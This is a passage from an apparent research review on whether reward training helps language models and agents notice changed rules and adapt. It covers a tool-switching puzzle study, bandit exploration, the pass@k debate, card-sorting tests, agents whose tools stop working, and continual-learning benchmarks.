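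The program that produced the training games calculated these probabilities correctly but acted on them differently. After each failure it switched tools with probability π, so it switched 21% of the time after one failure and 57% after two. A model that learned to predict the games perfectly would switch at the same rates. The researchers measured how closely a model matched these rates by its switch probability, which is its probability of using the hammer divided by its total probability of using the hammer or the key.

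The standard model had 10.7 million weights and a vocabulary of 108 words. Before any reward training, its switch probability was 22% after one failure and 56% after two, almost the same as in the games. For rules that appeared often in the text, the models were off by less than two percentage points on average. They also switched sooner for rules that changed more often.

When a rule had appeared in only 900 games, each failure changed the switch probability less than when the rule had appeared in many more. This is the opposite of what Adams's rats might suggest, which is that the most familiar rules would be the hardest to give up. The difference probably arose because extra lever-pressing gave the rats no practice with spoiled pellets, while extra games gave the models more examples of a player reacting to failure.

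### How reward changed the choices

Reward-based training paid the model 1 for leaving the room within a limited number of moves and 0 otherwise. It changed the switch probabilities as follows:

| How often the rule changes | Failures so far | Probability that it has changed | Switch probability before | Switch probability after | Better tool for a last attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 | 21% | 22% | 10% | Key |
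| 5% | 2 | 57% | 56% | 77% | Hammer |
| 30% | 1 | 68% | 67% | 84% | Hammer |

In each case, the model came to choose the better tool more often. On a last attempt after two failures, the hammer succeeds 57% of the time and the key 35%, so picking the hammer 77% of the time instead of 56% raises the success rate from 47% to 52%. On a last attempt after one failure, the key succeeds 63% of the time and the hammer 21%, so switching to the hammer less often raises the success rate from 54% to 59%. On new problems, reward training closed 74% to 95% of the gap between the base model's reward and the best possible reward.

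The key opens most chests, so the model used the key in most rewarded games. Even so, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found no sign that reward made the model less likely to switch tools, as long as the base model switched fairly often. The model switches tools during a game, while its weights are fixed, so the result supports the argument from meta-reinforcement learning that reward can train a policy to weigh evidence.

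Reward did not make the model's probabilities more accurate. Before reward-based training, its probability of picking the hammer was also a good estimate of the probability that the rule had changed. Afterwards, it was 10% when the correct estimate was 21%, and 77% when the correct estimate was 57%. These figures describe only how the model acts. The researchers did not examine the network's internal workings, so it might still contain a better estimate.

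### When the right action is rare

The next experiment made the right response, switching tools after two failures, rarer in the training data. Some of the games still came from the careful program, but the rest came from a slower one that kept trying the usual tool until it had failed four times, which was too late to win within the move limit. By changing the mix, the researchers varied how often the model saw a switch after two failures, from 1 in 23 of those decisions to 1 in 23,000.

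Nine out of ten runs with groups of 4 or 16 attempts learned the switch when it appeared once in 23 decisions, but none of 90 runs learned it when it appeared once in 232 decisions or less often. Reward training even reduced the small probability that the base model gave the rare switch by between a quarter and a half. The model almost never tried the hammer at the right moment, so training had few successes to reinforce, while the key kept earning rewards on ordinary chests.

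The researchers tested each run on nine rules, each with its own obstacle and usual tool. Of 210 runs, 138 learned to switch tools for none of the nine rules, 53 for all nine, and 19 for some. In one successful run, the model never tried the alternative tool for one of the obstacles during reward training, yet its probability of switching tools for that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. It had evidently learned something like "after the usual tool fails, try the other one", much as Harlow's monkeys learned a rule that worked for objects they had never seen. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues suggest that success on any obstacle strengthens a shared mechanism because all the rules have the same structure, but they have not tested this explanation.

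### Counting the groups that succeed

With the same number of attempts, larger groups did worse. When the switch was at its most common, nine of ten runs learned it with groups of 4, but only three of ten with groups of 64 and one of ten with groups of 256. The explanation starts from a feature of the group method, which learns nothing from a group whose attempts all fail. Let q_i be the base model's chance of switching after two or three failures and winning, in a single attempt at problem i. The expected number of groups with at least one such win is

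D = Σ [1 − (1 − q_i)^N]

where N is the number of attempts in each group and the sum runs over every group in the run.

A simplified example shows how group size matters. Each run makes 102,400 attempts, or 25,600 groups of 4. The rule has changed in about 1,280 of these groups, and about half of those, 640, allow enough moves to switch after two failures. If each attempt has a 4% chance of a winning switch, a group of 4 contains at least one with probability 1 − 0.96⁴ = 0.15, so the run can expect about 96 successful groups. The same number of attempts makes only 400 groups of 256, and only about ten of those involve a changed rule and enough moves. Nearly all ten will contain many winning switches, but the run still gets only about ten successful groups, compared with 96 for groups of 4.

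Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues fitted a curve to the results of 400 runs:

P(the run learns to switch) = 1 − exp[−exp(−5.75 + 3.47 log₁₀ D)]

A run's chance is about 10% with 10 expected successful groups, 50% with 35, and 90% with 80. The researchers reason that a second success adds little to a group that already favours the hammer. But in the advantage formula, each extra success among many failures still adds to the push towards the hammer. The experiments are therefore better evidence that groups matter than this explanation is.

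Judging by the count, the model may also need only more training to learn a switch it "could not discover." When the switch occurred once in 232 decisions, 15 of 20 runs learned it with four or eight times the original training budget. The curve gives 15.1, but it seems to have been fitted partly to these runs, so the match is weaker evidence than a true forecast would be. By the same curve, a switch ten times rarer would need about 40 times the original budget for an even chance of being learned.

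Repeating problems also helps. With groups of 256, one of ten runs succeeded when 400 problems were each shown once, and all ten succeeded when each was shown eight times. In another test, with groups of 4 and the number of groups fixed, six of ten runs succeeded when every problem was new, and all ten succeeded when each problem was shown 32 times. The count predicts about six successes under both conditions of this test because it uses the base model's chance of success, but practice on a problem raises that chance before the problem is shown again. After 100 steps, the chance of a winning switch had grown six-fold on problems the model had seen eight times.

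Restarting from the base model discards this progress. When the researchers split one training budget into eight restarts, only three of ten attempts succeeded, compared with nine of ten when they used the same budget for a single long run. Failed runs did little lasting harm, since 21 of 30 learned to switch when their training continued.

In a further 840 runs, the team varied the learning rate, the optimiser, details of the group method and the size of the model, from 1.3 million to 85 million weights. Under every setting, the number of successful groups predicted the outcome better than the number of attempts or distinct problems did. However, the number of successful groups required was less stable, and a lower learning rate doubled or tripled it. The threshold of 35 is therefore specific to this puzzle and this training method.

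### Exploration in larger language models

A model that keeps using the key in the puzzle at least sees it fail, but an agent in a bandit task learns about a lever, or arm, only by pulling it. Bandit tasks therefore test whether reward makes a language model better at gathering information. The experiments below do not test how well the model notices a change, because the payoffs stayed the same throughout each episode.

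A standard method called UCB, for upper confidence bound, scores each arm as

average reward so far + C√(ln t / n)

where t is the number of pulls so far, n is the number of pulls of that arm, and C sets how much the method explores. It then pulls the arm with the highest score. The second term grows while an arm goes unused, so UCB eventually returns to every arm.

Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, tested Google's Gemma 2 models, with 2, 9 and 27 billion weights, on text versions of multi-armed bandit tasks. With ten arms and 50 pulls, the smallest model tried about 40% of the arms and the larger ones about 65%. The models soon settled on the best arm they had found. The smallest also tended to repeat whichever action was most common in its input, even when that action gave low rewards.

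When the researchers asked the largest model to calculate UCB scores and act on them, it identified the right arm in 87% of its written calculations. But in those cases it chose the arm that had performed best so far nearly three times as often as the arm its calculation favoured.

Reward training raised the share of arms the smallest model tried by about 12 percentage points, after an initial drop. It also reduced the model's regret, the reward it lost by not always pulling the best arm, but the model still explored too little. An extra reward for trying a new arm raised the share tried from about 50% to 70%. The largest improvement came from making the model try every arm at the start. The 27-billion-weight model then did nearly as well as UCB even without reward training, which showed that it could use the information well once it had it.

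*When Greedy Wins* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) appears to contradict this. The researchers trained Qwen 2.5 models with 3 and 7 billion weights on five-armed bandits, and reward made the larger model greedier. Over 300 pulls, it chose the arm with the best average so far 92% of the time, up from 65%. It also chose the arm that was actually best more often, 80% of the time instead of 63%. The smaller model did not improve with rewards based on the arms' payoffs, but it did learn when rewarded for copying UCB.

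The difference may come from how the models behaved before training. Schmied and colleagues' smallest model left more than half the arms untried, so it could increase its reward by exploring more. The larger Qwen model already spread its choices widely and could do better by settling on a good arm. In both cases training shifted behaviour toward higher reward, as it did with the key and the hammer.

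The Qwen researchers warn that average reward can hide a serious failure, in which the agent gives up on the best arm for good. The untrained model never did this in their tests. The model trained on the arms' own payoffs had abandoned the best arm by pull 150 in about three of 64 episodes, but so had UCB. A clearer problem appeared in the model rewarded for copying UCB, which did so in six. In its written reasoning, that model had settled on a different formula for exploration:

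C√(ln(n + 1) / n)

This version contains no t, so an arm's score does not change while the model ignores it. With C at 0.5, an arm pulled four times gets a bonus of 0.32 under this formula. Under UCB, its bonus would be 0.49 after 50 total pulls and 0.60 after 300. An agent that followed the altered formula exactly might never return to an arm after a few bad results, and so miss any later improvement. The training episodes lasted only 50 pulls and the arms never changed, so the model had little reason to keep rechecking them.

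### Whether reward training goes beyond the base model

The rare switch is one example of a wider dispute about reward-trained language models. Some researchers think reward training mostly makes a model more reliable at what it could already do occasionally. Others think it can also produce abilities that the base model lacked. The usual test is pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

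In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this test to models with 7 to 32 billion weights, using mathematics, coding and image-based problems. The reward-trained models did better with a single attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts grew. On one set of mathematics problems, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems in 128 attempts than its reward-trained version did.

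A made-up example shows how both results can hold. A base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After reward training, it solves A 90% of the time and never solves B. Its average success rate on one attempt rises from 16% to 45%. Given 256 attempts at each problem, the base model is almost certain to solve both, while the trained model can solve only A.

To check whether the base model's successes after many attempts were lucky guesses, Yue and colleagues read solutions to the school arithmetic problems that each model rarely solved. The base model had at least one properly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the reward-trained model for 23 of its 25. Models trained on solutions written by a stronger model, by contrast, outperformed base models at every number of attempts. This fits the argument about information, because a written solution can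 supply steps that a reward for the final answer cannot. Yue and colleagues limit their conclusion to current methods and suggest that longer training, better exploration or repeated interaction with an environment might change it.

Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) reply in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a falling pass@256 does not prove that a model learned nothing new. If a model solves a problem once in eight attempts, its estimated chance of solving it within 256 is almost 100%. More training on that problem can barely improve that score, but it can make the model lose rare solutions to other problems. In their run with a 7-billion-weight Qwen model, single-attempt accuracy on two harder tests rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth passes through the data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

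After some training, the model could solve problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it could no longer solve a larger number of others. Some of these gains could be luck, because a problem that the base model solves on average once in 200 attempts has a 28% chance of going unsolved in 256.

Their stronger evidence comes from training only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, with a penalty for each failed attempt. This raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. The penalty shifts probability from the failed responses to the model's other possible responses, but does not identify the right answer. The average push towards a correct response is also roughly proportional to the probability it already has, so the method still depends on the starting model. This result nevertheless qualifies the title of the puzzle study, whose experiments did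 not include such a penalty.

A fuller version of the method matched or beat the base model's pass@256 on four tests, but the difference was at most 0.4 percentage points on three of them. On the fourth, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, it solved 19 and the base model solved 16. The method seems better at preventing losses than at adding new abilities. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reports a similar result for its own method, which gained mainly by keeping the ability to solve problems that the base model could sometimes solve. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes the more optimistic claim that a suitable sequence of training problems can extend a model's abilities beyond those of its base model.

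In *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, Bangera and Gupta (2026) followed a model with about a billion weights through 13 stages of reward training on school arithmetic. The model's single-attempt accuracy rose from 58.0% to 61.3%, and the share of problems it solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) rose from 94.5% to 96.9%. The researchers also inserted mistakes into worked solutions and tested how well a simple classifier could detect them from the model's internal activity. The classifier did about equally well at every stage, so they conclude that training changed the model's final answers more than its reasoning.

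That conclusion goes further than the data. The pass@256 figures come from 128 problems, so the rise amounts to three problems. The first stage examined was already 200 steps into reward training, so an early change could have gone unnoticed. The model could also have changed how it plans a solution while still representing arithmetic mistakes the same way. Even so, the study adds to the evidence that a model can improve without much change in what it represents internally.

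Reward-based training can improve a model's scores even when the rewards are inaccurate. Clay and colleagues trained a Qwen mathematics model on 100 mathematics problems with random rewards, and its test scores rose. Random rewards contain no information about which answers are right, so the training must have strengthened tendencies that the model already had. The same training cut another model's score on school arithmetic, that of OLMo 3, from 86% to about 32%.

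For a system that must respond to change, the solutions lost in reward training may matter more than the ones gained. In the made-up example, reward training eliminated a method that worked 2% of the time. If the problems later changed so that only this method worked, further training would have no successes to reinforce, whereas the base model would still succeed about once in 50 attempts.

### How far the results from small models carry

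The largest model in the puzzle experiments had 85 million weights, about a hundredth of the size of the larger Qwen models in these studies. Between 1.3 million and 85 million weights, model size made no detectable difference to the number of successful groups needed. But when Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues tried to predict the results for one model size from the others, their fit failed, so they have no basis for predicting how many successful groups a much larger model would need.

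There is better evidence that the starting probability matters. Clay and colleagues changed it directly in their film-quotation task by first training models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights either to produce the line or to avoid it. An 8-billion-weight model that never produced the quotation in 10,000 attempts still never did after reward training. When the researchers first raised its probability of producing the quotation to 43%, the same reward training brought that probability to 100%. The small model that failed from a 0.5% start had still reached 10% by the end, so a longer run might have been enough, as in the puzzle.

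The experiment was repeated with a competition mathematics problem that a 7-billion-weight model solved 4% of the time. Rewarding only the right answer raised the success rate to 10%, while giving partial credit for correct intermediate steps raised it to 92%. However, this was a single problem, and the researchers knew which steps to reward.

The sudden spread of learning to all nine rules is harder to extend to large models. In the puzzle world, every rule has the same structure, and one short habit solves them all. A coding assistant might need to read an error message in one case, check the date of a document in another, and ask the user in a third. Learning to do one of these would not necessarily help it do the others. But a large model has seen many kinds of correction in ordinary text, so it may try the right response much more often than a small model whose training games rarely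 contained it.

As a first test on a larger model, Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues gave OLMo-3-7B the puzzles in ordinary language and told it that even the right tool fails about 20% of the time. After one failure, the final version switched 95% of the time for rules it held weakly and 74% for rules it held strongly. It switched more after a failure than the base model did, but this comparison covers all of the developers' further training, so it cannot isolate the effect of reward. It is also unclear whether the model should switch so readily, because nobody knows how often it should expect these everyday rules to change. The researchers could not run the reward experiment itself because the model won only 60% of normal games, and almost all its losses came from replies that were not valid moves.

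## Tests of finished AI systems when the rules or facts change

Like the puzzle test of OLMo-3-7B, tests of commercial AI systems cannot isolate the effect of reward. Developers combine pre-training on text, imitation of written examples and reward-based training. They then place the model inside a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, which tools it can use and what it keeps from earlier work. When such a system ignores new evidence, any of these could be the cause.

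The harness alone can make a large difference to how much work a model completes. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) tested six models on the same 600 work assignments under two harnesses, Hermes-Agent and OpenClaw. When the models could submit each assignment twice, they completed an average of 28.2% under Hermes-Agent and 16.8% under OpenClaw. Each model had the same weights in both runs, so its training cannot explain the gap.

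Tests of finished systems can show how well a product handles a change, and some compare the same system with and without earlier experience. The weights normally stay fixed during these tests, so any improvement has to come through the model's input, which may include notes that the harness has saved.

### Two card-sorting results that seem to conflict

Psychologists have used the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test since the 1940s to measure how easily people give up a rule that has stopped working. Each card shows one or more coloured shapes, and the participant matches it to one of four other cards by colour, shape or number. The experimenter says only whether each match is right, and changes the matching rule without announcing it. Two teams gave versions of this test to language models in 2025 and reached opposite conclusions.

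*Visual Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Level Cognitive Flexibility* (Hao, Alexandre and Yu, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each run had 64 cards, and the matching rule changed after ten correct matches in a row. When the models read descriptions of the cards and reasoned step by step, they averaged 4.6 to 5.0 completed rules per run over ten runs. Thirty people averaged 4.7. The models did about as well when the researchers replaced the cards with planets that differed in orbit, atmosphere and number of moons, so the models were probably not just remembering a famous test.

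de Langis, Park and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Robust Cognitive Evaluation of LLMs*, gave a text version to six open models with 7 to 72 billion weights. Each model sorted 102 cards under each of 30 wordings of the prompt, and the rule changed every 10 to 15 cards. The models were right only 27% to 44% of the time, while earlier studies had put people at 70% to 80%. Guessing among the three cards that matched on some feature would score about 33%. The models did not improve as they saw more cards under the same rule, and their accuracy declined over the course of the test.

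The main difference is that de Langis and colleagues did not let the models reason in writing, because the human version asks for quick answers. When Hao and colleagues also required immediate answers, their models completed only 0.3 to 0.5 rules on average, even with text descriptions. Both teams therefore found that models fail when they have to answer at once, and Hardwick's experiments showed a similar effect of time pressure in people. But the teams tested different models, so it remains unclear whether the six open models would have succeeded if they had been allowed to reason in writing.

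A low score on this test is also weak evidence that a model has trouble abandoning old rules. When the models Hao and colleagues tested answered text questions immediately, they made 10 to 16 errors per run by sticking to an old rule and 23 to 30 errors of other kinds. In most runs they never completed even the first rule, so their main problem was finding a rule at all.

### Inferring that everything has reversed

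Zeng and Wang (2026), in *Abstract representational geometry supports inference in large language models*, used a task in which the participant sees one of four made-up words, such as "baf" or "teq", and answers left or right. A correct answer earns $5 or $25 and a wrong one earns nothing. From time to time, the correct answers for all four words reverse without warning, so a participant can infer from one mistake that the answers for the other three words have changed too.

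Suppose the participant gets "baf" wrong just after a reversal. A learner that stores a separate answer for each word will correct only "baf" and then get the other three wrong in turn, while one that has grasped the structure will reverse all four answers after the first mistake. The participant's answer to the next word, which it has not yet seen under the new rule, therefore helps tell the two apart.

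Zeng and Wang collected 41 sessions from people, 27 from commercial models and 328 from open models. They counted a session as showing inference if accuracy on that next word was reliably above chance. In the sessions that qualified, people were right more than 90% of the time and open models about 80%. These figures are partly due to selection, since sessions with low accuracy could not qualify. The share of sessions that qualified is more informative. It was lower for models than for people, and higher for larger open models than for smaller ones.

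The researchers also found a difference inside the open models. In the sessions with inference, the upper layers represented the current rule separately from the displayed word, in an arrangement similar to one that other researchers had recorded in the human hippocampus. When Zeng and Wang adjusted the training of these layers to encourage that arrangement, inference became 2.7 times as common. This suggests that the arrangement helps produce inference, though ordinary training had produced it only some of the time.

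### Agents whose tools silently stop working

In card sorting and reversal learning, the only task is to find the rule, but an agent at work may have to notice that a tool has become unreliable while doing something else. In *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, Ye (2026) gave agents 90 consecutive scheduling requests and three groups of tools to handle them. The groups had different names but did the same job, and only one worked at any time. The working group could change after requests 15, 40 and 65. The tool descriptions stayed the same, and calls to the other two groups returned only a failure message.

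Ye ran four models 16 times each. From every run he continued along several branches, including one in which the working group did not change at request 40. The table gives the percentage of the next 25 requests that each agent completed:

| Model | Working group stays the same | An earlier working group returns | A group that never worked before takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98 | 100 | 87 |
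| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94 | 75 | 66 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 100 | 99 | 60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80 | 74 | 39 |

All four models did worst when a new group became the working one. An agent that had tried that group earlier had seen only failures, so it had reason not to try it again. Schmied and colleagues' models also explored too little in their bandit tasks. DeepSeek's runs tended to use the working group either almost every time or hardly ever, depending on which group the agent had settled on early in the run.

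GPT-5.5 hedged by calling several groups at once. This completes the request if any of them works, but it wastes calls and lowers Ye's main measure of adaptation, which multiplies together the share of calls that went to the working group after each change. An agent that always calls the working group and one other has a share of 0.5, so after three changes it scores 0.5³ = 0.125, even if it has completed every request. A low score can therefore come from an agent that is stuck or from one that is hedging.

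Ye then added an instruction to reuse whichever tool had worked most recently and to switch groups after a failure. An agent that followed it exactly, trying each group in turn, would make at most two failed calls after each change. GPT-5.5's average score rose from 0.14 to 0.86, and DeepSeek's from 0.38 to 0.74. MiMo's barely moved, from 0.13 to 0.15, and Gemini's rose only from 0.25 to 0.32. After the working group changed, MiMo missed the new one on 44% of requests, up from 34%. MiMo and Gemini mostly kept to their routines despite the instruction.

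The instruction's effect on GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek suggests that they could already track which tools worked but did not do so by default. Written reasoning was not enough to make them do it, since Ye ran the models at medium reasoning effort wherever their providers allowed it. The tests also differ in how much an agent can learn from a single failure. In Zeng and Wang's task, one mistake identifies the new answers to all four words. In card sorting, it still leaves two possible rules. In Ye's test, it leaves two groups of tools, and nothing indicates that the failure means a lasting change.

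### Measuring what experience adds

A strong model can score well on a long series of problems without learning anything from the earlier ones. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, dealt with this by running each system twice. In one run it kept its experience from problem to problem, and in the other it started every problem afresh. Their normalised gain is

gain = (r_with − r_without) / (r_max − r_without)

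where r_with and r_without are the average rewards with and without experience, and r_max is the highest possible average. The gain is the fraction of the available improvement that experience delivered.

In one of the six domains, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database of product reviews. It earns more for a correct answer if it makes fewer exploratory queries. Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, running the model Claude Sonnet 4.6, averaged 0.205 per question without experience and 0.551 with it. The maximum is 1, so its gain was (0.551 − 0.205) / (1 − 0.205) = 43.6%.

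The best average gain over all six domains was 25.4%. It came from Sonnet 4.6 with the simplest kind of memory, which keeps the entire history in the model's input. The totals for each domain show how uneven its learning was:

| Domain | What experience can teach | Gain (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Sales forecasts | Growth rates that persist across stores | 71 |
| Database questions | How the tables are laid out | 25 |
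| Radio monitoring | Which channels exist, including silent ones | 24 |
| Fixing software bugs | Where the relevant code and tests are | 23 |
| Patient survival | How hidden factors affect survival across studies | 7 |
| Poker | The habits of each opponent | 3 |

Sales forecasting supplied nearly half of the total. Without it, the average would have been about 16%.

Asawa and colleagues conclude that keeping the full history works better than dedicated memory systems, but their results clearly support this for only some of those systems. With GPT-5.4, the full history gave a gain of 20.1%, compared with 7.8% for a notepad that the model maintained itself and 8.6% for ACE, a system that builds up a playbook of lessons. But Mem0, which extracts memories and retrieves the most relevant ones, achieved 20.2%. With Sonnet 4.6, Claude Code, which compresses long histories, averaged 23.9%, too close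 to the full history's 25.4% to tell which was better. The tests also used series of only 12 to 120 problems. Over months of work, the full history would no longer fit into a system's input, and the system would have to choose what to keep.

### Old beliefs and hasty lessons

The database changes halfway through the questions about it. One table gets a new name and loses some rows, while a new table takes over its role. Updated electronics prices go into a new column, but the old column stays, so a query that worked earlier may run without error and return an outdated price. Asawa and colleagues report that agents often formed a wrong belief about the database early and kept it, even after feedback that their answers were wrong.

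A system can also do worse when it relies too heavily on experience. In the poker domain, the opponent's style changes four times over 120 hands. Sonnet 4.6 won 317 big blinds (the larger of the two compulsory bets) when it started every hand afresh, but an average of only 115 when it kept a notepad. Five of the twelve systems did worse at poker with experience than without it, and seven did worse at predicting patient survival. The researchers ran each version without experience only once, so some of the smaller drops could be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for the large drop with the notepad. Asawa and colleagues attribute such drops to outdated beliefs and false generalisations in the stored material.

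One of their examples shows an agent overreacting to its latest result. After scoring 0.945 out of 1 at forecasting furniture sales, it decided it had overestimated sales of a bed in New York and predicted they would stay at about 228 a year. After its next score, 0.936, it decided it had underestimated sales of the same bed and predicted they would rise from 321 to 580 over five years. A learner following the Rescorla-Wagner rule swings back and forth in much the same way when α is too large.

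Another agent failed to use what it had seen. It was estimating survival for 36 groups of patients from a series of medical studies that each recorded different facts about their patients. By the fifteenth study, it had seen evidence relevant to the groups missing from the current data. But it decided that those groups belonged to some other study and gave 28 of them the same three survival figures.

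A single system can thus keep one belief too long and drop another too soon. Making it revise all its beliefs more readily would reduce errors of the first kind and increase those of the second. It needs to estimate more accurately how reliable each piece of evidence is and whether that evidence is still current.

### Worked examples, solved puzzles and a year in business

Cheng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AHABENCH*, varied the kind of experience a system receives before a fixed test. In one part, a model learned a computation from an example and then applied it to a new input. The example came with either a full lesson, meaning an explanation and working code, or only the final answer. All seven models did much better with the full lesson. Qwen 3.6 Plus solved 94% of 50 new problems after the full lesson and 6% after seeing only the answer, while GPT-5.4 solved 78% and 34%.

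This fits the earlier argument about information, since a final answer contains much less information than working code. The high scores mainly show that models can run a procedure they are given. Seeing only the answer still helped the stronger models somewhat. On the problems that GPT-5.4 answered under all three conditions, it solved 56.5% with no example, 73.9% after seeing an answer and 95.7% after the full lesson.

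Cheng and colleagues also gave five models mystery stories to solve by asking up to 20 questions. Before the final story, each model saw the solutions to six others and good lines of questioning for them. Only Qwen 3.6 Plus had a statistically clear gain from seeing these, improving from 24.5 to 37.1 points out of 100. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored highest, at 44.4, but had already scored 41.6 without the earlier stories. The experiment used only seven stories, so it could have missed a moderate benefit for the other models.

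In the third part, agents ran a simulated vending business for a year. Doubao Seed 2.0 Pro repeatedly tried to stock products that did not fit the machine's small slots. In three of five runs it eventually found products that fit, and it recovered, but it went bankrupt in the other two. It finished with an average profit of $495, but its balance over the whole year averaged a $10 loss. The agent saw summaries of only its eight most recent steps, which may partly explain its slow learning. Other models did far better under the same limit, and Gemini 3.1 Pro ended the year with an average profit of $5,530.

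*Continual Learning Exam* tests more recent models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. It has 120 tasks of five levels each, drawn from jobs in fields such as finance, engineering and healthcare. Later levels build on earlier ones. In one task, an agent lists the differences between two versions of a processor design, and later has to use that list to repair the older version. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, completed 47.7% of the levels and finished all five levels in 28 tasks.

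The score of 47.7% understates how well Opus 5 did on the levels it attempted, because a failed level ends the task and all later levels count as failures. Opus 5 attempted only 378 of the 600 levels and passed 286 of those, or 76%. Among the tasks that reached each level, its pass rates from the first level to the fifth were 86%, 66%, 69%, 85% and 70%. Although these rates do not fall steadily, they are not evidence of learning, because the later levels have more requirements and the hardest tasks have often ended by then.

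Agents got a second attempt at each level they failed, after feedback naming the type of requirement they had missed, and the overall score counted these attempts. Across 17 systems, this raised completion by a median of 5.3 percentage points over a run with single attempts. Some of that gain could come from trying twice. The paper acknowledges that measuring what agents retain from one task to the next would require a matched run with their memories erased between tasks. Asawa and colleagues' comparison is therefore better evidence about learning, even though it used older models.

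### How these results compare with the controlled experiments

The finished systems, like Lampinen and colleagues' networks, did best when someone else had selected the relevant experience for them, as in AhaBench's full lessons. They improved less, and less consistently, when they had to work out for themselves which parts of their experience mattered. The weak results for notepads and playbooks are therefore compatible with the large benefit Lampinen and colleagues found from memory.

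After reward-based training, the small models in the puzzle study changed tools at roughly the right time, while some of Ye's agents kept calling broken tools for dozens of requests. These results seem to conflict, but the small models were trained on millions of games in which rules changed at known rates. Nobody knows how often Ye's models had encountered a tool that stopped working permanently, or whether their developers had ever rewarded them for noticing.

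Test results also depend on what a system has been told about failures. OLMo-3-7B usually switched tools after one failure, despite a warning in its prompt that even the right tool sometimes fails. Ye's agents had no such information, and two of the four adapted much better once they were given instructions on how to respond. The same model might seem too ready to switch in one test and too reluctant in another, so a score from either test is a poor measure of its general flexibility.

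The modest gains from earlier puzzles also don't count strongly against the argument that reward can train a system to adapt. Harlow's monkeys practised on hundreds of rewarded problems, whereas Cheng and colleagues' models saw six solved stories while their weights stayed fixed. To test the argument directly, researchers would have to train a language model on many series of such puzzles and reward it for using what it learned from earlier puzzles to do better on later ones.

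## Training systems to adapt with their weights fixed

Researchers have trained small networks over series of related attempts since at least 2016, using meta-reinforcement learning. The network gets several tries at an unfamiliar task, and training rewards it for how well it does over all of them together. What it finds out in an early try can therefore earn it more in a later one. The usual procedure is:

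1. Draw a task at random from a large collection and clear the network's memory.
2. Let the network attempt the task for several episodes, keeping its memory from one to the next.
3. Add up the reward from all the episodes.
4. Adjust the weights to make behaviour that led to a high total more likely.
5. Start again with another task.

After many rounds, the researchers freeze the weights and give the network new tasks. From then on, only its memory can change.

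Suppose each task has a prize worth 1 in one of ten boxes, and the same box holds the prize in every episode. In each episode, the agent can open one box or take a guaranteed reward of 0.2. An agent trained on single episodes would do best to take the guaranteed reward, because a random box is worth only 0.1 on average. Over ten episodes, always taking the guaranteed reward earns 2, while opening a new box each time until the prize is found, and then returning to that box, earns 5.5 on average. Training the agent on its total reward over the ten episodes therefore makes it worthwhile to open boxes that turn out to be empty.

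To follow this strategy, the network must keep a record of which boxes it has opened and whether one of them held the prize. It therefore needs its past actions and rewards as inputs, along with its observations, and its memory must carry over between episodes. If the prize sometimes moves, the network also needs some record of how old its evidence is.

### From levers to simulated worlds

Yan Duan and colleagues called their 2016 version RL², for "fast reinforcement learning via slow reinforcement learning". The slow part is training the weights, and the fast part then takes place in the network's memory. They used a recurrent network, which carries an internal state from one step to the next. On bandit tasks of up to 100 pulls, it earned about as much as methods that mathematicians had designed for such tasks. With 50 levers and 500 pulls, however, it earned about 439, compared with 464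 for the Gittins index, a classic method for these problems. In small mazes where its only input was a camera image, its successful routes took an average of 52 steps in the first episode and 39 in the second.

In 2018, Jane Wang and colleagues at DeepMind gave a similar network a version of Harlow's two-object problem. With its weights frozen, it chose almost perfectly from the second trial onwards, even with pictures it had never seen. They also tested a network on a bandit task whose payoffs were stable in some periods and changed often in others. It revised its choices faster in the changeable periods, as if it had raised the learning rate α, although no weight had changed. On the two-step task, it chose in the pattern expected of a planner. As Akam, Costa and Dayan had pointed out, that pattern alone cannot establish that a learner plans.

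Algorithm Distillation, which Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, reaches a similar result by imitation. They ran an ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm on many tasks and recorded its actions, from its clumsy first attempts to its skilled later ones. Then they trained a transformer, the type of network used in language models, to predict the next action in these records. Because the recorded agent keeps improving, predicting its next action well requires working out from its earlier attempts what a slightly better agent would do. On new tasks, the transformer improved from episode to episode with its weights fixed, and it often needed fewer episodes than the original algorithm. A transformer trained only on the actions of agents that were already skilled did not improve in this way.

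In 2023, DeepMind extended meta-reinforcement learning to a vast collection of tasks in a simulated three-dimensional world, training an agent called AdA (adaptive agent). The agent had to discover hidden rules, such as which objects turn into something else when they touch. It improved on unfamiliar tasks within minutes, which its developers judged comparable to the pace of human players. Its scores kept rising over as many as 13 tries at a task, although it never had more than six in training.

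These experiments are strong evidence that training can produce rapid learning without weight changes. But in the main tests of RL², Algorithm Distillation and AdA, the task was unknown at the start and then stayed the same until the experimenters cleared the network's memory and moved on to another task. The network therefore didn't have to give up anything it had learned earlier in the same task. Of the experiments described here, only Wang and colleagues' changed the payoffs while the network still remembered the old ones.

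### What counts as proof of adaptation

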